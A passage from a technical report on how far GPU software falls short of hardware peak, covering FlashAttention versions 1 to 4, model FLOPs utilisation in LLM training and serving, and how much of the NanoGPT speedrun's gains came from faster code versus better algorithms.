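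The speedup for whole models depended heavily on the code used for comparison. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as two widely used programs, but beat the speed record for training BERT, another language model, by only 15%. The BERT texts were half as long, so attention was a smaller share of the work, but the record-setting code was presumably also much better tuned.

### Four versions

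The table gives the best speeds for each version, mostly in the forward pass (the calculation without training) on long texts.

| Version | Chip | Peak of the chip (TFLOP/s) | Best speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 312 | | 30–50% |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| 2, unchanged | H100 | 989 | 335 | 35% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
| 3, unchanged | B200 | 2,250 | does not run | |
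| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

Version 1 fixed the memory traffic but still fell well short of the speed of ordinary matrix multiplication, which reaches 80–90% of peak on the A100. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, traced the gap to how the kernel divided its work. Version 1 gave each head of each text to one processing block, so two long texts with 16 heads each would occupy only 32 of the A100's 108 blocks. Version 2 also divides each text among several blocks. Within a block, it gives each group of threads its own queries, so the groups need not exchange partial results. It also postpones the division by ℓ to the end, because an operation outside the tensor cores takes 16 times as long as one inside them. Together these changes roughly doubled the speed.

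On the next chip, the H100, the same code reached only 35% of peak. Dao expected the chip's new instructions to make it another 1.5 to 2 times faster, and version 3 achieved about that speedup. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, attributed the shortfall partly to version 2 not using those instructions and partly to its design, which ran most steps one after another. The H100 can load data, multiply matrices and calculate exponentials at the same time, but only if the program schedules them to overlap.

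On the H100, exponentials already took half as long as the matrix products. With 128 entries per list, attention performs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, but the chip's tensor cores are only 256 times faster than its exponential unit. If the chip did the two in turn, its tensor cores would be idle for a third of the time. Version 3 has two groups of threads take turns, so that one calculates exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. Separate threads only load data. In one test, the kernel ran at 661 TFLOP/s with all of these techniques, 582 without the overlap between softmax and matrix products, and 570 without the specialised threads.

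### Why matrix multiplication stopped being the limit

In each processing block, the B200 performs twice as many matrix operations per cycle as the H100, but no more exponentials. It also reads its shared memory, the on-chip memory that feeds the tensor cores, no faster than the H100 does. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cycles each part of the chip needs for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys.

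| Part of the chip | Forward pass (cycles) | Backward pass (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Exponential unit | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Shared memory | 768 | 3,328 |

In the forward pass, the two matrix products on such a tile take 4 × 128³ operations. A processing block performs 8,192 per cycle, so they take 1,024 cycles. The tile's 128² exponentials, at 16 per cycle, also take 1,024 cycles. On the H100, whose tensor cores are half as fast, the matrix products would take 2,048 cycles. In the backward pass, shared memory needs 30% more time than the tensor cores, so even perfect overlap would leave the tensor cores idle for almost a quarter of the time.

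Version 4 reduces the load on the exponential unit by calculating 10–25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. To find 2^3.25, for instance, it splits the number into 2³ × 2^0.25. Computers store a number's power of two separately, so multiplying by 2³ only changes that part. A polynomial with four terms gives 2^0.25 as 1.1892, correct to four decimal places. The polynomial's largest error is below 0.01%, while rounding the result to 16 bits can introduce an error of 0.39% anyway.

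The kernel also skips most of the corrections to the running totals. In the example above, it could have kept the old maximum of 2 for the second tile. The totals would then have been 354.08 and 11.475, with the same quotient, 30.86. Corrections are needed only to stop the numbers from growing too large, so version 4 makes one only when the totals would otherwise be off by a factor of more than 256. For the backward pass, it uses a new feature that lets two processing blocks share the input to a matrix product, so each loads only half of it. This cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, 5% more than the tensor-core time.

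The result was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, the neural-network library from the chip's own manufacturer, NVIDIA. It was up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a language that makes GPU programming easier but gives the programmer less control. According to a blog post by the developers, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, they released their code eight months before the paper and helped NVIDIA adopt its techniques, and the latest cuDNN is now about as fast as their kernel.

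The 71% is relative to NVIDIA's advertised peak, which assumes a clock of 1.85 GHz. Relative to the 2,500 TFLOP/s calculated earlier, which assumes the chip's highest clock, it would be 65%.

Softmax also limits the speed of attention on other companies' chips. *FlyWheel* (2026) describes the same problem on Google's TPUs, where the running softmax can hold up the matrix units. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) found that softmax took up most of the kernel's time on a Hexagon processor, a low-power chip without an instruction for exponentials.

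### How much is left

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) tried to improve on version 4 in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, a September draft. In most of the tests without a causal mask (a rule that lets each token see only earlier ones), their kernel subtracts a number fixed in advance instead of the running maximum, so it needs no corrections. It also uses a less accurate exponential that takes less computation. On the B200, it reached 1,787 TFLOP/s, or 79% of peak. Across 24 tests, it was on average 7.3% faster than version 4, though it was 13% faster in the unmasked forward pass and 1.5% slower in the masked one.

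Part of this gain comes from reduced precision. The largest relative error in one of the backward pass's results rose from 0.24% to 1.5%, and the unmasked version can produce invalid numbers if the scores leave a certain range. The gain is therefore only partly an implementation gain.

In a profile of the unmasked forward pass, the tensor cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so at a fixed clock speed a better schedule could speed up the kernel by at most 3.7%. The test capped the chip's power at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000. Under that cap, the kernel averaged about 1,130 TFLOP/s over several text lengths, only half of peak, probably because the chip lowered its clock to save power.

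On long texts, every version since the second has come within a factor of 1.4 of peak on the chip it was written for. Performance is further from peak on short texts. With 1,024 tokens and a causal mask, Stashuk and colleagues measured 720 TFLOP/s for version 4's forward pass, or 32% of peak, because there is less work to overlap and the tiles take unequal amounts of time. Reaching peak would make it about three times faster, but their own kernel was 4% slower than version 4 in this test, so much of that speedup may be out of reach.

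### What a new chip does to a tuned kernel

Between versions 2 and 4, the best attention speed rose by a factor of 7.0, from 230 to 1,613 TFLOP/s, while the chips' peak speed rose by a factor of 7.2. Three years of expert work therefore did not raise the share of peak speed that attention reached, but without that work the share would have fallen by half on the H100 alone. Version 3 could not run on the B200, which does not support the H100's matrix instructions.

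Even a revised model of the same chip can make an optimisation obsolete. The B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200, and *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) notes that version 4's settings turn off the polynomial method on the B300. Speeding up one step also tends to make another the bottleneck. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) tested 4-bit attention on the B300, whose tensor cores are 1.5 times as fast in that format. On one long text, the kernel ran at 2,945 TFLOP/s, slightly below the 2,998 it reached on the older GB200, probably because other steps of softmax now took up more of the time.

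Kernels need retuning again for the fourth generation, Vera Rubin. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (September 2026) tested matrix-multiplication kernels that the company's engineers had tuned for the B200. Run unchanged on the new chip, they reached 42% of the limit with 4-bit numbers and 44% with 8-bit numbers. The old instructions process 32 bytes per step, but the new tensor cores can take 64. Switching to the wider instructions barely helped at first, because the kernel couldn't supply data fast enough. After the engineers enlarged the tiles and loaded more data in advance, the 4-bit kernel went from 14.7 to over 22 thousand TFLOP/s, out of a possible 35 thousand. They had spent only a few days with the chip, so there is probably more to gain.

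Chip makers design their hardware for plain matrix multiplication, yet it still lost more than half of its potential speed in the move. A measured gap therefore applies only to a particular chip at a particular time. For a well-studied kernel, the gap is likely to be a factor of 2 to 3 when a new chip generation arrives and then shrink to well under 2 as programmers adapt.

### New algorithm or better implementation?

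The people who worked on FlashAttention have described it both as a new algorithm and as a software optimisation. Dao and colleagues call it "a new attention algorithm". A blog post by NVIDIA calls it "an algorithmic breakthrough", but adds that it computes the same mathematical result as standard attention. Shah and colleagues, who include Dao, list it under "software optimization", separately from methods that approximate attention.

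The case for calling FlashAttention a new algorithm rests on its memory use. The standard version needs extra memory that grows with the square of the text's length, while FlashAttention's grows only in proportion to the length. A change in growth rate usually indicates a different algorithm. Dao and colleagues also proved that FlashAttention reduces main-memory traffic from the order of N² to N²d²/M, where N is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each list, and M is how many numbers fit on the chip. They showed that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every M. With typical sizes, d²/M is around a twelfth. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that traffic and arithmetic both still grow with the square of the length, though the constant for traffic is much smaller.

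However, FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, up to rounding, and does at least as much arithmetic. That makes it an implementation gain by the definition used for the matrix product, where tiling also cut memory traffic without removing any operations. Approximate methods are a clearer case of algorithmic change, because they calculate only part of the score table or replace it with something smaller. Many of them did far less arithmetic than standard attention but were no faster in practice, because their designers had ignored memory traffic.

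FlashAttention took more than routine tuning to find. The transformer, the network design built around attention, dates from 2017, and Dao credits the running softmax to a 2018 paper by Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein. FlashAttention came out in 2022 and was 2 to 4 times faster than the optimised code of the time. Measuring the gap in 2021 against the best existing program would have missed that speedup.

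## Training and serving large language models: how much of the hardware is used

A fast attention kernel speeds up only one part of a language model's computation. A training run also includes many other operations, data transfers between thousands of chips, and crashes. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) covers the whole run and counts only the operations that the model requires.

### From tokens per second to MFU

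During training, a language model predicts each next token of a text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, to predict better. For each token, it multiplies nearly every parameter by an input and adds the product to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass takes another 4, because it works out how the error depends on each matrix's inputs and on its weights, and each of these costs as much as the forward pass. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, use the resulting rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token to estimate training costs. It gives

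MFU ≈ tokens per second per chip × 6 × number of parameters ÷ peak FLOP/s

Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, each chip processed 18,812 tokens per second. About 7.5 billion of the parameters take part in matrix products, and the rest form a table that the model only looks things up in. The calculation is therefore:

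- 6 × 7.5 billion = 45 billion FLOP per token
- 18,812 × 45 billion ≈ 847 TFLOP/s
- 847 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 34%

Hu reports 43.6% for the same run because Hu's rule also counts attention, which adds 12.9 billion FLOP per token for texts of 8,192 tokens. That rule includes every pair of tokens, although each token in this kind of model attends only to earlier ones. Leaving out the unnecessary half gives 39%. The same run can therefore have an MFU of 34%, 39% or 44% depending on the rule, so a difference of a few points between published figures means little unless they use the same one.

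Outright mistakes can cause much larger errors. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 chips with a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in NVIDIA's clusters. The correct figure was 18%. The software had calculated MFU as if parts of the model worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, when they worked on lists of 512.

### Measured values

Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) reached an MFU of 38–43% on H100 chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) cites published values of 40% to 70% for training leading models. Developers are more likely to publish their good results, and everyday figures are lower. Pedersen and colleagues found that training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% they describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU.

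The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives an unusually full account of a recent training run. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. Reflection calculates that the main training stage ran at 21% of the hardware's peak speed, counting 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use and leaving out attention and repeated calculations.

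The last column of the table shows 1 ÷ MFU, the largest speedup that better software could bring on the same chips.

| Training run | Chip | Counting rule | MFU | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | Standard MFU, 16-bit peak | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6 |
| 608 NVIDIA jobs, 2025 (average) | H100 | Training software's own count, with some errors | 25% | 4.0 |
| Hu's 8-billion-parameter model | GB200 | Parameters and attention | 43.6% | 2.3 |
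| Beam, steady running | GB300 | Parameters in use only | 21% | 4.8 |
| Beam, including slow periods after restarts | GB300 | Parameters in use only | 18% | 5.6 |

A chip with a lower MFU can still do more useful work if its peak speed is higher. Beam reached 21% of its newer chips' peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, or about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip. Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% of a 989 TFLOP/s peak, or about 375 to 425 TFLOP/s per chip.

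Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% in a later stage with texts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with 512,000. Part of this drop probably comes from the counting rule, which leaves out the operations needed for attention. These were only about 2% of all operations in the main stage, but their share grows with the length of the text.

### Where the rest of the speed goes

**Communication between chips.** No single chip can train a large model in reasonable time, so developers split the model and the text among thousands of chips. The chips then have to exchange partial results within each layer and combine their corrections to the parameters after each step. The connections are slow compared with the chips. Each of Beam's chips could send 900 billion bytes per second to others in the same rack, but only about 50 billion to other racks. Van Berkel cites a performance model in which communication takes 20%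 to 50% of the time needed to train a 175-billion-parameter model, depending on the chip generation.

Software can hide some of this time by calculating while data is in transit. But Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, found that training was sometimes slower when calculation and data transfer overlapped more, because the ways of splitting the work that allowed more overlap also required sending more data. They also tuned different training frameworks for the same model on identical hardware, and the best configuration they found for one framework took up to three times as long as the best for another. The software optimisation gap between these professional programs is therefore up to a factor of 3, and it could be larger if a faster configuration exists.

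One late chip can hold up thousands of others that need its results. Python pauses occasionally to free unused memory, and if each chip's program does this at a different moment, every pause delays the whole run. Reflection turned off the automatic pauses and made all the programs pause together every 50 steps. It also found that a minor kernel, which rescales each layer's numbers, occupied so many processing blocks that data transfers could not start. Replacing that kernel cut the time per step by 10%. Pedersen and colleagues describe a more wasteful case, in which a debugging option left on by accident made 256 chips check every exchange of data through their slow host processors. Removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

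The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the chips have. Many programs therefore discard some of these results and calculate them again later, which is called recomputation. A program that repeats the whole forward pass performs 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' examples, 256 GB200 chips trained a video-generation model at a reported MFU of 26%. Including the repeated operations raised the figure to 33%, close to the 34% shown by the chips' activity counters. Pedersen and colleagues treat this change as correcting an error. But by the usual definition, MFU counts only the operations the model requires, so 26% is the right value. The other 7 percentage points are work that a chip with more memory could skip.

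**Small matrices.** Tensor cores work on blocks of fixed size, and kernels pad incomplete blocks with zeros. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2–3% extra operations from this padding when the size was a multiple of 128, and about 5% otherwise. Below 512 rows, the extra work could exceed 50%. Small matrices also have lower arithmetic intensity. Both problems are worse in mixture-of-experts models, because each expert receives only some of the tokens and so works with smaller matrices.

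**Restarts.** MFU leaves out the time when a run is not making progress. Beam's main training stage lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 chips and recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but the run took another 50 minutes to reach 95% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before fully recovering. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that contributed to the finished model, although the rest includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. After fixes, the share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

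The overall figure follows from the number of tokens. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 2,050 per second per chip over the 21.9 days:

2,050 × 6 × 23.4 billion ≈ 288 TFLOP/s, or 12.8% of peak

A run with an MFU of 21% therefore achieved about an eighth of its chips' theoretical maximum. If the share of productive time had been 92% throughout, the same training would have taken about a sixth less time, even without faster kernels.

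### The ceiling on training gains

With the same chips, model and number format, a run with an MFU of 40% can become at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times faster. Wani and colleagues estimate that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take 1.26 million H100-hours at an MFU of 38%. At an MFU of 100%, it would still take about 480,000 H100-hours.

The practical limit is lower. If the reduced clock that held the H100 to 74% of peak in a long matrix multiplication also applied to a training run at 40% of peak, the largest possible speedup would be a factor of 1.85. Memory bandwidth also limits some training steps, and some data transfers cannot be overlapped with computation. Beam seems to have more room for improvement, with a factor of 4.8, but better code for the same model cannot recover all of it. Some of the losses come from Beam's mixture-of-experts design, which performs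 few operations for each parameter that the chips have to store and synchronize.

Better software could therefore speed up training by a factor of at most about 2.5 in well-run projects and about 5 in average ones. These factors are far smaller than the 53,000 for the Python program, which fits the idea that the possible speedup is smallest where computing bills are largest.

### How "BF16 MFU" can pass 100%

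The GB200's tensor cores are four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so their 4-bit peak is 10,000 TFLOP/s. Hu trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with several 4-bit methods but still divided the training speed by the 16-bit peak. The result, "BF16 MFU", shows how fast training is compared with a 16-bit run at the hardware's peak speed, so it can exceed 100%.

| Method (GB200) | Tokens per second per chip | BF16 MFU | Final training loss compared with 16-bit |
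|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18,812 | 43.6% | |
| 4-bit, NVIDIA's library | 27,622 | 64.0% | +1.3% |
| 4-bit, similar number format, Hu's kernels | 32,491 | 75.3% | +2.7% |
| 4-bit, coarser scaling, with an extra step to spread out extreme values | 37,247 | 86.3% | +2.1% |
| 4-bit, coarser scaling, without that step | 37,877 | 87.7% | +6.5% |

On the newer B300 chip, the fastest method reached 39,307 tokens per second and a BF16 model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 101%. Part of the increase over the GB200's MFU arises because Hu uses a lower 16-bit peak for the B300 (2,250 TFLOP/s) than for the GB200 (2,500 TFLOP/s). With the GB200's peak, the B300's MFU would be 91%.

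The chips were still far from fully used. In the fastest GB200 run, about 42 of the 58 billion FLOP per token used 4-bit numbers, while attention and the model's last layer stayed in 16-bit. At peak speed, the two parts would take

42 billion ÷ 10,000 TFLOP/s + 16 billion ÷ 2,500 TFLOP/s ≈ 4.2 + 6.4 = 10.6 microseconds per token

The run took 26.4 microseconds, so its utilisation was 40%, slightly below the 43.6% of the 16-bit run. Most of the twofold speedup came from using a format that the chip processes faster, which also reduced accuracy somewhat. The best estimate of an implementation gain in Hu's results is the factor of 1.18 from replacing NVIDIA's library with Hu's own kernels for a similar format. The two runs also differed in batch size and in how they treated extreme values, so this factor doesn't isolate the effect of the implementation.

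The same effect can work in reverse. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 chips that sometimes switched, for debugging, from a mix that included shorter formats to 16-bit only. Its speed hardly changed, so the shorter formats were bringing almost no benefit, but its MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

### Serving one user

Serving a model means running it to answer requests. The model first reads the prompt and can process all its tokens at once in large matrix products. It then writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For a single user, the hardware therefore multiplies each weight matrix by one vector at a time, which is the memory-bound case described earlier.

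Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit weights on a B200 chip, which has a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second and a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights and perform 2 FLOP per parameter:

- Reading: 140 billion bytes ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second = 17.5 milliseconds
- Calculating: 140 billion FLOP ÷ 2,250 TFLOP/s ≈ 0.06 milliseconds

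However good the code, the user gets at most 57 tokens per second, and the chip's utilisation stays just under 0.4%.

Operators raise utilisation by batching, which means answering many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. The table shows the ideal case, in which reading and calculating overlap perfectly.

| Users in the batch | Reading (ms) | Calculating (ms) | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Utilisation |
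|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 0.06 | 57 | 57 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 914 | 57 | 6% |
| 64 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3,660 | 57 | 23% |
| 281 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 16,100 | 57 | 100% |
| 512 | 17.5 | 31.9 | 16,100 | 31 | 100% |

Batching up to 281 users would add no time per token if the weights were all the chip had to read, but each conversation also has its own keys and values for attention, which the chip must store and read again for every token. In a Llama model of this size, they take up about 0.33 million bytes per token of text, or 2.6 billion for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. A B200 has room for about 180 billion bytes, and the weights fill 140 billion of them, so only about 15 such conversations fit. The chip then needs 22 milliseconds per token, and its utilisation is about 4%. Operators can raise utilisation by spreading the model over more chips, storing it in shorter number formats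 or choosing a design with smaller keys and values.

Large batches also make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a setup in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut output per chip from about 5,900 to 200. An operator who sells fast answers may therefore accept low utilisation.

### How close serving comes to the memory limit

For small batches, it makes more sense to compare a program's speed with the limit set by memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, did this for GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. In a 4-bit format, each token requires reading about 21 billion bytes of weights. Eight B200 chips can together read 64 trillion bytes per second, so the limit for a single user is about 3,000 tokens per second. With 8-bit weights, it is about 1,500.

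Conventional serving software fell far short of this. Its best result was 114 tokens per second, on the newer B300, with 8-bit weights, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The main obstacle is that the software starts thousands of kernels one after another, and each has to be set up, wait for the others and write its results to main memory. These delays are short, but the calculations for a single user are also short, so the delays take up much of the total time.

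A program called TileRT removes most of the pauses by running the whole token-generation process in one continuous kernel. It reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, three times the best conventional result at the same precision. With shorter prompts, it reached 494 tokens per second, about a third of the limit. Arithmetic utilisation has to be tiny when serving a single user, but by this comparison the conventional programs still had a software optimisation gap of at least about 3.

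To reach this speed, the tested version of TileRT serves only one request at a time, so conventional software gets more total output from each chip. Its developers also have to work out a new schedule for each model design, and in August 2026 it supported only a few models.

### Gains from software updates on unchanged chips

Repeated tests on the same chips show how much room serving software had to improve. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, MLPerf and InferenceX. In MLPerf, companies tune their own systems and submit the results under common rules. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* calls the April 2026 results only partially comparable, because the chip makers chose different systems, models and scenarios. SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX tests itself. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous testing across hundreds of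 chips under this benchmark, originally called InferenceMAX.

Companies report speedups from software updates ranging from 9% to almost threefold. NVIDIA attributes gains of up to 2.7 times in the April 2026 MLPerf round to updates of its serving software on the same Blackwell Ultra chips. That figure is a maximum, and a company can choose which of its many results to highlight. In an earlier blog post, NVIDIA wrote that updates to its serving software had doubled the speed of the B200 on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that the cloud company Lambda ran Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version 9% faster on the same B200s after updating NVIDIA's basic software.

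Independent measurements show even larger gains for newly released models. PyTorch's blog post *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* uses public InferenceX data on one serving program, SGLang. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, SGLang produced about 2,200 tokens per second per chip while giving each user about 50 tokens per second. By June, it produced 11,200 per chip at the same speed for each user, five times as many. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), which covers chips from Huawei, NVIDIA and AMD, reports a 100-fold improvement within 26 days. A factor that large probably reflects a first version that was barely ready.

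Only part of the fivefold gain came from better implementation. The June version used multi-token prediction, in which an extra part of the model that needs little computation predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. This is a change of method because the chip reads the weights less often per token but performs extra operations for predictions that turn out wrong. NAND Research lists the same technique among the causes of NVIDIA's MLPerf gains. Other items on its list, such as merging several kernels into one and giving prompts and answers to separate groups of chips, count as implementation gains because they leave the model's calculations unchanged. None of these sources reports the two kinds of gain separately, so 2.7 and 5 are upper estimates of what better implementation alone achieved.

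The age of the model seems to matter more than who measured the gain. Llama 3.1 had been public for well over a year when Lambda gained its 9%, so programmers had already had time to find the large savings. DeepSeek V4 had a new design, and its first serving programs had to work on the day of its release, before anyone had tuned them. An estimate of the hardware needed for a new model can therefore fall by a factor of several within two months on the same chips, but it may barely move for an established model.

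## Separating faster code from better algorithms

DeepSeek V4's fivefold gain came from both better code and a new way of generating tokens. Most published rates of "software progress" also combine implementation gains with algorithmic gains. These rates compare the time, money or computation that a task takes now with what it took a few years ago. They are informative about the software optimisation gap only if we can separate the two kinds of gain.

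### How to split a speedup

The cleanest way to separate the effect of faster code from that of a better algorithm is to write two algorithms in both slow and fast code, then compare the four programs, changing one factor at a time. The running times below are invented.

| | Basic code | Tuned code |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
| New method | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |

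The total speedup is a factor of 10. Tuning the old method gives a factor of 2, and switching methods then gives a factor of 5. If the switch comes first, it gives a factor of 2.5, and tuning then gives a factor of 4. Both ways of dividing the speedup are correct, and they differ because the new method benefits more from tuning than the old one does.

People rarely write all four programs, so most estimates rely on counting operations instead. On the same hardware,

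speedup = (old FLOP ÷ new FLOP) × (new FLOP/s ÷ old FLOP/s)

The first factor approximates the algorithmic gain and the second the implementation gain. The approximation fails when a new method needs fewer operations but is harder to run at high speed, as with approximate versions of attention that did less arithmetic but ran no faster. It also fails for shorter number formats, which raise the second factor even though they change the method.

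Since the factors multiply, a factor's share of the total has to be calculated with logarithms:

share = log(factor) ÷ log(total speedup)

In the example, tuning accounts for 30% of the speedup if it comes first and 60% if it comes second.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It trains on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, until its loss on pages it has not seen is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change the model, the training method and the code, but not the text or its order.

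The starting program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others, took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That is a 31-fold speedup in under two years on unchanged hardware. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds (1.35 minutes), according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), written by one of the people who set it.

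METR used an AI coding assistant to sort the records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deep ideas and breakthroughs added only a further factor of 1.5. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and inventions by 1.6.

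These categories don't separate faster code from better algorithms. METR's examples of shallow ideas include upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, which improves the implementation, and lowering the cap on the model's output scores, which changes the model. METR also sorted the records by the part of the system they changed. Most early records changed the model's architecture, and kernel improvements became more common later.

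### How much of the speedup came from systems work

The project page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), lists the first 41 records with a short description of each. Eight of the records seem to come only from changes to how the program runs on the chips.

| Record | Change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Spread the extra work of a new optimiser over the eight chips | 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.16 |
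| 7 | Newer PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 22–25 | Faster data exchange between chips, newer PyTorch | 3.014 → 2.896 | 1.04 |
| 27 | Special kernel for one kind of matrix product | 2.863 → 2.817 | 1.02 |
| 36 | Fewer separate data exchanges | 2.527 → 2.495 | 1.01 |
| All eight | | | 1.36 |

The 41 records combine to give a 19.7-fold speedup, excluding two occasions when the organisers re-timed an old record. The eight in the table therefore account for about 10% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another twelve records include some systems work or a shorter number format, usually along with changes to the model. Counting their full speedups would raise the systems factor to 4.4 and its share to 50%.

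Record 12, one of the largest mixed records, cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. The new code used FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention code, to process stretches of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. It is unclear from the descriptions how much each change contributed.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's breakdown of July to October 2025, narrows the range for that period by roughly estimating how many seconds each change saved. Changes to the model and the training method saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering changes saved about 9, including 3 from installing the third version of FlashAttention. By this count, about a third of the savings came from engineering, although the author doesn't say how the estimates were made and some changes are hard to classify. For instance, the new matrix kernel multiplies a matrix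 by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so the kernel calculates half of it and copies the rest, which is faster partly because it does less arithmetic.

Counting operations gives a much lower figure. In early 2025, the project page (in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*) put the record at 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, while Karpathy's program had needed 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. Training was 15 times faster, but the model also read 13.7 times less text:

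- Karpathy's program: 10 billion tokens ÷ 2,700 seconds = 3.7 million tokens per second
- Early 2025 record: 0.73 billion tokens ÷ 180 seconds = 4.1 million tokens per second

Only a factor of 1.1 came from processing tokens faster. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, estimated the FLOP behind each record and also found a factor of about 1.1 for the whole period from 2024 to 2026. That would be 3% of the 31-fold speedup. The FLOP estimates are approximate because AI systems made them from the records' logs.

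The two approaches disagree because they measure different things. Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting the parameters) that lets the model learn about as much from two-thirds of the text but needs extra calculation after each step. Record 6 then spread that calculation over all eight chips. This implementation gain made record 6 faster than record 5, but it mostly removed time that record 3 had added, so it hardly shows in a comparison with the starting program. Much of the speedrun's systems work probably kept new methods from running slowly.

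There is also a ceiling on what better code could have achieved. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the starting program performed

6 × 124 million × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

in 2,700 seconds on eight chips. That comes to 344 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Without a new method or a shorter number format, nobody could have made it more than 2.9 times faster. Even this unreachable limit would be less than a third of the 31-fold speedup on the logarithmic scale. The starting program already used FlashAttention and kernels that combine several operations, so the speedrun began much closer to expert code than Leiserson's matrix example did.

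### What the timings leave out

Separating faster code from better algorithms takes care, even in a contest with strict rules. The organisers require statistical evidence that a new record reaches the target loss, but they waived this for contestants who changed only the systems code, since the results should have stayed the same. Later tests showed that records 23 and 24 had an average loss of 3.281, slightly above the target, and that records 22 and 25 probably did too. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, suspected the cause was a change he had made while re-timing record 21, when he altered the constants that convert part of the model to 8-bit numbers.

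The record times also leave out compilation. The first time the program runs, PyTorch takes about seven extra minutes to generate its kernels, which is three times as long as the training run took in late 2025. After record 21, the organisers banned a setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of compilation, so a program run only once would take much longer overall.

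Differences between machines can also hide small gains. When djdumpling's team ran the previous record on eight rented H100s, it took 85.9 seconds, compared with about 81.8 on the contest's official machine. This 5% difference, on the same model of chip, is larger than the gain from most recent records.

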